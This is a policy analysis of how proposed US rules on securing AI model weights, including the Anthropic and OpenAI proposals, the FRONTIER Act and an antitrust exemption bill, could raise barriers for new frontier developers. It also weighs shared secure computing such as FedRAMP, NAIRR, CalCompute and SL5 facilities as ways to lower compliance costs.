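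Industry certification gets a low burden rating because developers would help write the requirements, but companies founded afterward would have had no part in writing them. Leading developers would sit on the consortium's committees with security experts, while government officials would attend without a vote. If large customers then started asking for the certificate, new developers would have to meet a standard that their competitors had helped write.

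Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly talked to companies about a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. In September 2026 the White House settled for a looser arrangement, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight signed by six AI companies (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

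### What Anthropic proposed

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for federal law. The proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue figure is the same as in the state laws. The spending test would also cover companies that those laws mostly exempt, such as the frontier startup in the earlier example. The $200 million startup and the academic group would have no duties.

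The framework would require a covered developer to have a security programme that could withstand both outsiders and insiders and was "scaled to the consequences of compromise", but it doesn't name a security level. The developer would have to test its defences regularly with simulated attacks and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness it found. It would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt, which goes further than SB 53. Outside evaluators with special access to a model would need suitable security of their own, so small testing companies would bear some of the cost.

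The cost for a challenger depends on whether a regulator interprets "scaled" to mean SL3 or SL5. For a company that spends $1 billion a year, SL3 would be a minor expense and SL5 a major one.

Anthropic also left a gap in how the security duty would be enforced. It lists civil penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and its suggested grounds for blocking a model all concern risk assessments. Neither list includes poor security, although a regulator could penalise a company for lying about its security. If Congress adopted those lists unchanged, the duty would be less of a barrier to entry but would also do less to prevent theft.

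Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned from security to speed in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

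*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Neither list includes a duty to guard model weights. Embedded evaluators would make guarding them slightly harder, because each one is another insider to vet. A team of five would add 5% to the headcount of a 100-person company and 0.1% to that of a 5,000-person laboratory.

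A limit on how fast companies can improve their models could affect competition much more than the security programme would. If it applied only to the most capable models, companies behind the frontier could catch up. If it set the same maximum rate for every company, the leaders would keep their lead.

### What OpenAI proposed

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked for "mandatory, capability-based" federal rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The rules would include stronger cybersecurity protections, but Lehane didn't say how strong. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared ways of reporting incidents. These would help regulators compare developers but would not require developers to protect model weights.

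OpenAI had already published a blueprint for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint gave far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would need. Until somebody fills in those details, nobody can estimate what the rules would cost a new developer.

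The FRONTIER Act, a more specific bipartisan bill before Congress, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time OpenAI had supported such a federal mandate. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would also create a public register of large developers and treat unauthorised access to weights as a serious incident even if it caused no harm. Reporting a theft costs little compared with preventing one, so the incident clause is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market.

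### An antitrust exemption for security

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies cooperate on AI security without breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. It sets no security standard. Just Security argues that fear of antitrust lawsuits is a central reason developers don't work together on these risks. Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers that Schiff's office listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

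The bill would let companies share information and practical help, including software, hardware and staff. This could make security cheaper for a small developer, because a large developer could warn it about an attack or give it a tool that would have cost millions to build. But the bill would not require large developers to include small ones in this sharing.

Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI to reduce a security risk, as long as they notified the Justice Department first. This part is more dangerous for competition, because the bill doesn't restrict such agreements to the companies' own models. Suppose two companies that both rent out computing power and build AI models agreed not to rent to any developer below SL3. A startup without its own data centre would then face a strict security requirement that no legislature had passed. It might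 not see the reasons, since the government would have to keep the notice confidential.

The bill states that its permission to share information and help doesn't allow boycotts or price-fixing, but it doesn't state this for agreements to delay or limit AI. The companies would still have to prove in court that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security, and the attorney general could ask a judge to stop them. A boycott with an obvious commercial motive would probably fail these tests, but one with a plausible security reason might pass. Congress could reduce this danger by extending the ban on boycotts to agreements to delay or limit AI.

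### The charge of capture

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, security researcher Niels Provos accuses Anthropic of seeking this kind of protection (Provos, 2026). Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers and outside evaluators. If the law made these a condition of selling a model, Anthropic's costs would barely change while its rivals' costs rose. Provos accepts that the thresholds exempt small laboratories, but argues that they apply to a challenger once it becomes "a credible threat". A challenger could meet the $1 billion spending test before it had any revenue.

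Provos also points to what Anthropic might gain. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, charges $4.40 for a million word fragments of output from its open-weight model GLM 5.2, while Anthropic charges $50 for the same amount from Fable 5. A rule that delayed or excluded cheaper models would protect Anthropic's prices.

Other critics care more about who holds power than about compliance costs. Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give large technology companies "the power to shape enforcement" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation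 bill*).

Provos is right about the spending test, but other parts of the argument are weaker. The framework says only that adding a capability test "may make sense" over time, but Provos writes that Anthropic proposes to replace the compute threshold with one. Provos also concedes that the financial thresholds may exempt GLM, so the price comparison shows what Anthropic could gain from a law broader than the one it proposed.

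Provos' case is mostly about government control over releases, which is separate from guarding weights. Provos recommends allowing only approved programs to run and blocking outgoing connections by default, and both resemble measures that RAND recommends for protecting weights. A law limited to weight security would therefore avoid many of Provos' objections, though the cost of complying could still keep a challenger out of the market.

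### How the developers reply

Lehane answers that federal rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly said much the same about smaller companies. Such an exemption would protect most startups, but the argument, like Wiener's defence of SB 1047, leaves out new companies trying to build frontier models.

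Lehane's better argument is that frontier laboratories already set most of their own rules, so public standards and independent checks would reduce their power. That would be true if a public body wrote the standards and had enough expertise to question what the laboratories told it. If it copied the laboratories' existing practices into law, they would keep their influence and new developers would have to follow those practices.

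Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture, and says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". He also writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He seems to mean that no company would fall behind by being careful. But a company trying to overtake Anthropic might not want every developer to keep its current position.

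### Motive and effect

The entry condition does not include the motive for proposing a rule. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for mandatory federal rules in 2026, but an audit costs a startup the same whichever position OpenAI takes. Provos also accepts this, and criticises the effect of Anthropic's proposal "whatever mix of safety conviction and commercial interest produced it".

A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good law. Even if Anthropic wants its rivals to pay for security that it already has, requiring that security might still prevent a theft that would harm millions of people. A proposal can also shut out small developers when the organization behind it has nothing to gain. RAND doesn't sell AI models, yet its sketch, which uses SL3 as the baseline, would burden universities far more than Anthropic's framework would.

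Developers' motives matter more when a law leaves the details for later. If Congress required security "scaled to the consequences of compromise" and asked a committee of developers to interpret the phrase, those developers' interests could determine whether a challenger had to meet SL3 or SL5.

### What evidence would show capture

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in several standards efforts, including Appia, which aims to make safety practices compatible across organisations and countries. As with the SL5 draft, taking part is only weak evidence of bias. Stronger evidence would be large laboratories outvoting smaller developers, or a standard requiring a method that only incumbents used when a cheaper one worked as well. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether auditors remained independent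 of the companies they audit.

It is also hard to infer incumbents' motives from the fact that they already meet many of the duties they propose. Anthropic, for example, committed to embedded evaluators and then asked governments to require them of other frontier companies. A company might do this to raise its rivals' costs or because it sincerely thought the practice was necessary.

The duties that companies avoid proposing are more informative. SL5 would probably take a larger share of a frontier startup's budget than of a large laboratory's, so a large laboratory that mainly wanted to exclude new rivals would have a reason to demand it. Neither Anthropic's framework nor Lehane's statement demands SL5. Both are vague about security, which looks more like an attempt to avoid expense or keep the rules flexible than to impose costs on others.

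Both companies have also accepted some rules that could hurt them. Anthropic proposed fines that grow with worldwide revenue and set out ways for the government to block its models. OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September, including one on AI auditors and one on independent assessors, and Lehane says it had previously declined to endorse some of the four.

Large developers' future demands would be a better test of this charge. If a leading laboratory reached SL4 and immediately asked Congress to require it of every frontier developer, with no time for the others to prepare, that would be fairly strong evidence of an attempt to exclude rivals, especially if the laboratory had opposed the same rule a year earlier. The charge would be much less convincing if the laboratory instead supported a gradual introduction and cheap access to secure computing for its competitors, because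 both would help them catch up.

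## Sharing secure computing and lowering the cost of compliance

A small developer can avoid the cost of building a secure data centre by renting space in one, because the provider divides the fixed cost among all its tenants. The American government has run a programme that applies this principle to cloud services since 2011. The programme saved companies and agencies a lot of repeated work, but for most of its history it was slow and hard for newcomers to enter. AI developers have no comparable arrangement for the highest security levels.

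### How tenants divide the cost

Suppose a secure facility costs S a year and has n tenants of equal size. Each tenant also has duties that it can't hand over to the provider, such as vetting its own staff, checking its own code and deciding who may use its weights. Let R be the fixed part of those duties and V the costs that grow with the tenant's computing and staff. The tenant's compliance cost is then:

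F = S/n + R + V

In the invented SL5 example, the fixed cost was $300 million a year. Suppose tenants can share $280 million of that, and each developer spends the other $20 million on its own duties. For the startup with a $200 million budget, V is $32.5 million: $22.5 million for protected hardware and $10 million for vetting and slower work.

| Tenants | Share of the facility | Startup's total cost | Share of its budget |
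|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $280 million | $332.5 million | 166% |
| 5 | $56 million | $108.5 million | 54% |
| 20 | $14 million | $66.5 million | 33% |

Most of the savings come from the first few tenants. Going from one tenant to five saves the startup $224 million a year, and going from five to twenty saves only another $42 million. This is encouraging, because few companies train frontier models and a shared facility wouldn't need to attract all of them. But even with a thousand tenants, the startup would pay R + V, which is $52.5 million or 26% of its budget.

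The academic group has the same problem at SL3. If tenants can share $12.6 million of the fixed cost and each pays the remaining $2 million itself, the group's cost falls from three times its budget to 95% of its budget with five tenants and 57% with twenty. To reduce its cost much further, the group needs someone else to take over most of R, such as a university office that handles compliance for many research groups.

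Real tenants differ in size, and a provider would probably charge by the amount of computing they use. That would help small developers, since a startup using 1% of the facility would pay $2.8 million towards it instead of $14 million. But the provider will want a profit, and keeping tenants' systems apart costs money. Tenants also depend on each other to stay. If two of the five left, each remaining tenant's share would rise from $56 million to $93 million.

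### What a FedRAMP tenant inherits

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that American agencies use. It has traditionally relied on NIST SP 800-53, a larger catalogue of controls than the one behind CMMC. A software company can meet some of these controls by running its product on a cloud that already has authorisation, which is called control inheritance. It works roughly like this:

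1. An accredited assessor examines the cloud provider's data centres and basic services, and the government authorises them.
2. The provider lists the controls it handles itself, those it shares with customers and those it leaves to them.
3. The software company builds its product on that cloud. It inherits the guards, locks and backup power. For a shared control it does its own part, such as managing the keys to storage that the provider encrypts. It remains responsible for its staff accounts, its code and its response to break-ins.
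4. An assessor tests the company's part, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
5. Other agencies reuse the results instead of starting again. They did this 350 times in the 2025 financial year, according to FedRAMP (2025).

Customers still have to monitor their own systems. GAO warns that agencies that don't monitor their cloud services well may not promptly notice attempted break-ins. Similarly, a startup could rent space in a highly secure facility and still have its model weights stolen because it gave the wrong person access.

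A FedRAMP cloud also wouldn't cover everything an AI developer needs, because FedRAMP is based on SP 800-53, one of the standards that don't fit AI training well. FAI points out that much of the data in a training cluster moves between machines inside the facility, so checks at the edge of the network don't cover it. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of a partly trained model that let them resume after a failure, and a thief could steal any of these copies. FAI recommends adapting the existing standards to AI instead of writing new ones.

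### Long waits and a faster route

FedRAMP authorised only a little more than 350 cloud services in its first 13 years. FedRAMP itself said that the whole process could be expected to take two to three years for a new service, and that the provider first had to find an agency willing to sponsor it. Many agencies struggled to sponsor even one new service a year because of the cost. A startup with good security but no government customer could therefore be unable to apply.

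FedRAMP doesn't publish a standard price for authorisation. Estimates commonly run from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, depending on how complex the service is and how much of it the company has to rebuild. A $2 million authorisation would use 1% of the startup's $200 million annual budget. The delay could easily cost more. If the startup expected to earn $10 million a year in profit from federal agencies, a two-year wait would cost it $20 million.

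The requirements also effectively forced companies to make separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP admits were worse and more expensive than the commercial versions. A developer that ran one system at SL5 and another for ordinary customers would have a similar problem, and maintaining both would be harder for a small team than for a large one.

In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a replacement authorisation process called FedRAMP 20x. According to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP 20x Pilot*, companies no longer need an agency sponsor, and they provide automated true-or-false checks that they can rerun at any time instead of a long written security plan. Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x roadmap* reports that some companies in the first pilot got authorisation in as little as three months, compared with 18 months or more under the old process. Knox Systems and Secureframe both sell services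 to FedRAMP applicants. By the end of September 2025, FedRAMP had authorised 13 of the 27 services submitted.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the new process to every cloud provider and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new applications under the old one. This should especially help startups, because they can apply before they have a government customer. But FedRAMP tested the process on less sensitive systems first, and in June 2026 it had not yet begun its pilot for Class D, the strictest class. Secure suppliers are scarcest at the strictest levels. MeriTalk's *The FedRAMP High Supply Crisis Is a Federal Security Problem* counts only 48 services with full authorisation at the High level in early 2025. Even that level is meant to protect government data, so it doesn't guarantee that a provider could keep model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

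### Public computing for academic groups

Four schemes could lower the cost of secure computing for AI developers, but none currently gives a startup somewhere to train a frontier model at SL3 or above.

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | Funding | Security | Who could train there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure part of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | Pilot | $35 million over five years to run NAIRR as a whole | Protects sensitive data, with no RAND level | Mostly academic groups with small models |
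| California's CalCompute | Planning | No published construction budget | Not yet set | Nobody yet |
| IFP's national SL5 facilities | Proposal | Would need tens of billions | SL5 | Not specified |
| SL5 Task Force | Draft standard | Supports design work, not data centres | SL5 | Nobody, since it has no data centre |

NAIRR gives American researchers free access to computing, data and AI models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and had served about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026, when *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced the $35 million for a centre to run it. That is $7 million a year, less than the $9.6 million that the minimum SL3 security team costs in the invented example. NAIRR still lacks permanent legal status, though a group of senators reintroduced a bill this year to provide it, according to MeriTalk.

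Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* explains that the secure part of NAIRR, led by the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, is for research on sensitive data. That is a different purpose from securing model weights. Oak Ridge National Laboratory already does something similar on its supercomputers. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *NCCS introduces CITADEL security framework* (2021) lists health records, personal information and data under arms export controls among the material CITADEL can protect. The same isolation and access controls would make weights harder to steal, but keeping hospital records private is much easier than stopping a state determined to steal a frontier model.

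NAIRR is also too small for frontier training. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists about 1,360 of Nvidia's H100-class chips, spread over five institutions. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would need nearly six years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that trigger the American state laws, so anyone who trains a model there has no duties under those laws. In the entry condition, NAIRR lowers K, the ordinary cost of entry, but not F, which was already zero. Its secure systems would matter more if Congress passed a law like the one RAND sketched, which would require baseline controls even for small models.

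Another difficulty for startups is that NAIRR projects must produce open, publishable results. Under the NAIRR Pilot's 2024 instructions, researchers who expect to create commercial intellectual property must make arrangements with individual computing providers. The program suits academic groups that plan to publish their weights. Some companies may be eligible, but a startup that wants to keep its weights secret is a poor fit.

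Universities have already used shared systems to meet a security rule. Since January 2025, the National Institutes of Health has required researchers who download certain genomic data to keep it on systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, the standard behind CMMC. UCSF's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data* lists several compliant systems that researchers can use, and says the requirement may raise their project costs. UC Riverside's *UCR Secure Research Enclave* describes a shared cloud system whose security is managed by the university's technical staff. In the sharing formula, the university takes over part of R as well as S. Neither university gives a cost per research group, but sharing means that each professor doesn't have to build a compliant system.

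CalCompute could eventually do the same for more people. SB 53 created it as a plan for a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, to expand access to computing. The law doesn't specify how secure the cluster should be. The consortium designing it would start only once the state had provided money, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In December, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported that the consortium was preparing a statewide assessment of computing resources. The consortium's report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027 and must estimate the cost, suggest sources of funding and propose how to choose users, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. That report would be a good place to set a security level.

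### A national effort to reach SL5

IFP proposes that the government share the cost of SL5 on a much larger scale. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would first study whether a highly secure AI data centre is feasible, then build small prototypes and finally full-scale facilities. The prototypes would run finished models but not train them from scratch. The full-scale sites would operate much like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Congress does not appear to have funded the plan.

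The effect on competition would depend on who gets space. IFP doesn't say how the government would choose tenants or what it would charge them. If the government gave most of the space to the two or three leading laboratories, taxpayers would be paying for security that smaller challengers had to buy for themselves. If it reserved some space for smaller developers and charged them by use, the facility could remove one of the largest obstacles to entering the frontier market. It would be better to decide the access rules before construction, when no company yet depends on the facility.

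The SL5 Task Force shares designs rather than buildings. IST says it is working with about 50 participants, including data centre operators, chip suppliers and decision-makers from AI laboratories. Besides the standard, it plans to produce a roadmap and working prototypes of new security measures. If it publishes the designs, developers won't each have to pay to develop the same measures.

The task force's goal of switching to SL5 within three to six months is realistic only for a developer that has already done most of the expensive work. A large laboratory can prepare its own sites and leave the strictest controls off until it needs them. A startup that rents its computing can switch only if its provider has made the same preparations, and the provider has little reason to make them unless someone pays for space that may never need SL5.

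### Free testing and other government help

The government can also reduce costs by doing some of the security work itself. Mitch and colleagues note that the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already test defence contractors' security for free. They suggest giving AI developers more access to government security testing and staff vetting.

IFP wants government teams to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and the passwords of real employees. Intelligence agencies would warn companies about planned thefts, and key employees would get security clearances faster so they could see the warnings. The government would also release some of its anti-tampering technology and pay for tools that make existing software harder to attack.

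Free testing would help small developers most relative to their size. In the hypothetical SL3 example, every developer pays $5 million a year for outside testing and tools. If government help replaced all of that spending, the $200 million startup's bill would fall by 27%, from $18.6 million to $13.6 million, while the large laboratory's would fall by only 1%.

But few people can convincingly imitate a foreign intelligence service, so the government would have to decide whom to test first. IFP would concentrate on "strategically important" systems, most of which probably belong to the largest laboratories. Testing also finds problems that the developer has to pay to fix. In RAND's sketch of a mandatory law, the testers would report their results to the regulator, so a free test could lead to an order to make expensive fixes.

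### Rules that wait for automation

Another way to protect small developers is to delay a rule until compliance is cheap. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a LawAI working paper, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. They call this condition an "automatability trigger".

Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain dangerous models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that make it much easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. Testing a model for this ability currently depends heavily on human experts, whom a small company might not be able to afford. The law would therefore begin only after the Secretary of Commerce had found an automated test that met three conditions:

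- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model.
- Every company covered by the law can buy it on fair terms.

At that price, testing would add only 0.1% to the cost of a $10 million model. A compute or revenue threshold exempts companies that probably can't afford to comply, but it doesn't limit the cost for a company just above the line. A trigger would limit the cost for every company, including a fast-growing challenger. FedRAMP 20x already uses automation to replace some paperwork, but it doesn't delay any rule until the automation is ready.

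The idea is less useful for weight security than for testing and reporting. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to automate much of cybersecurity, but they point out that a software agent can't physically guard a data centre. If AI halved the cost of the startup's SL3 security team, the bill would fall by $4.8 million, or about a quarter. At SL5, most of the money probably goes on buildings, hardware and slower work, so a trigger that requires a low compliance cost might never be met.

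Delaying security requirements is also riskier than delaying paperwork, because a late report still has some value, while a developer can't undo the theft of its weights. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous AI might arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. Legislators could require basic security immediately and apply the trigger only to audits and reports, which would reduce costs without leaving weights unprotected.

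If only a few companies sold these tools, a challenger might have to buy its compliance software from a laboratory it is trying to overtake. O'Keefe and Frazier worry that in that case the price would stay high and the benefits would go mainly to richer firms. They suggest that regulators might give companies credit for using approved tools only if several suppliers compete.

### Renting from a competitor

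Secure computing raises the same concern on a larger scale, since the biggest cloud providers compete with many of their customers. They have also invested in some of the leading AI laboratories: Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

Under the sharing formula, each of five tenants would pay $56 million a year for the SL5 facility. But if there were only one such facility, its owner could charge a tenant far more, because the tenant's alternative would be to spend $280 million a year on a facility of its own. The owner might keep most of the savings from sharing, or give the best space to the laboratories it had invested in. It could also guess a tenant's plans from how much computing the tenant reserved.

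Competition between providers would limit these problems, but strict security makes it harder to become a provider. A law that requires strong security could therefore also require large providers to rent out secure computing on fair terms, much as O'Keefe and Frazier's sample law does for compliance tools. Common technical standards would also help by making it easier for tenants to switch providers.

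A public facility would give developers an alternative, but it might be slow. Michael and Middelkoop say that NAIRR takes up to three months to choose projects and another one to three weeks to start them, although it answers small trial requests within two weeks. A professor can plan around that delay, but a startup might lose its chance to release a model before a competitor. Waits could be longer at an SL5 site. IFP wants its prototypes to serve government clients and also to take in, on an emergency basis, models that turn out to need protection after training. The government would have to keep some space empty for those models or move other tenants out.

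Even NAIRR depends partly on private companies. In September 2025, its cloud offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia were paused, while those from Microsoft, IBM and the smaller provider Voltage Park remained open.

### Many models in one place

A shared facility also gives thieves a more valuable target. Suppose twenty developers guard their models separately and each has a 5% chance of losing its weights each year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one developer loses its weights in a year is 64%. If all twenty share a facility with a 5% annual chance of a complete breach, the chance of any theft is only 5%, but a thief who succeeds gets every model. On average, one model is stolen per year in both cases.

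Sharing a facility is safer if stealing one frontier model would do most of the damage that stealing all of them would, and more dangerous if each additional stolen model adds much more harm. It is also more dangerous if holding many models in one place attracts attackers who would not have bothered with a single startup. The 5% figure would also change in practice. Twenty developers can afford better guards and engineers together than most of them could alone, but their shared facility will also face more determined attacks.

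Much depends on how well the facility keeps its tenants apart. FAI warns that an attacker who takes over a training cluster's management systems can spread across the whole cluster. FAI analysed only data centres with one owner and one tenant, and it expects other arrangements to complicate the problem. A provider could give every tenant its own hardware and management systems, so that a break-in at one wouldn't expose the rest. But the tenants would share less of the cost, and small developers would save less by renting.
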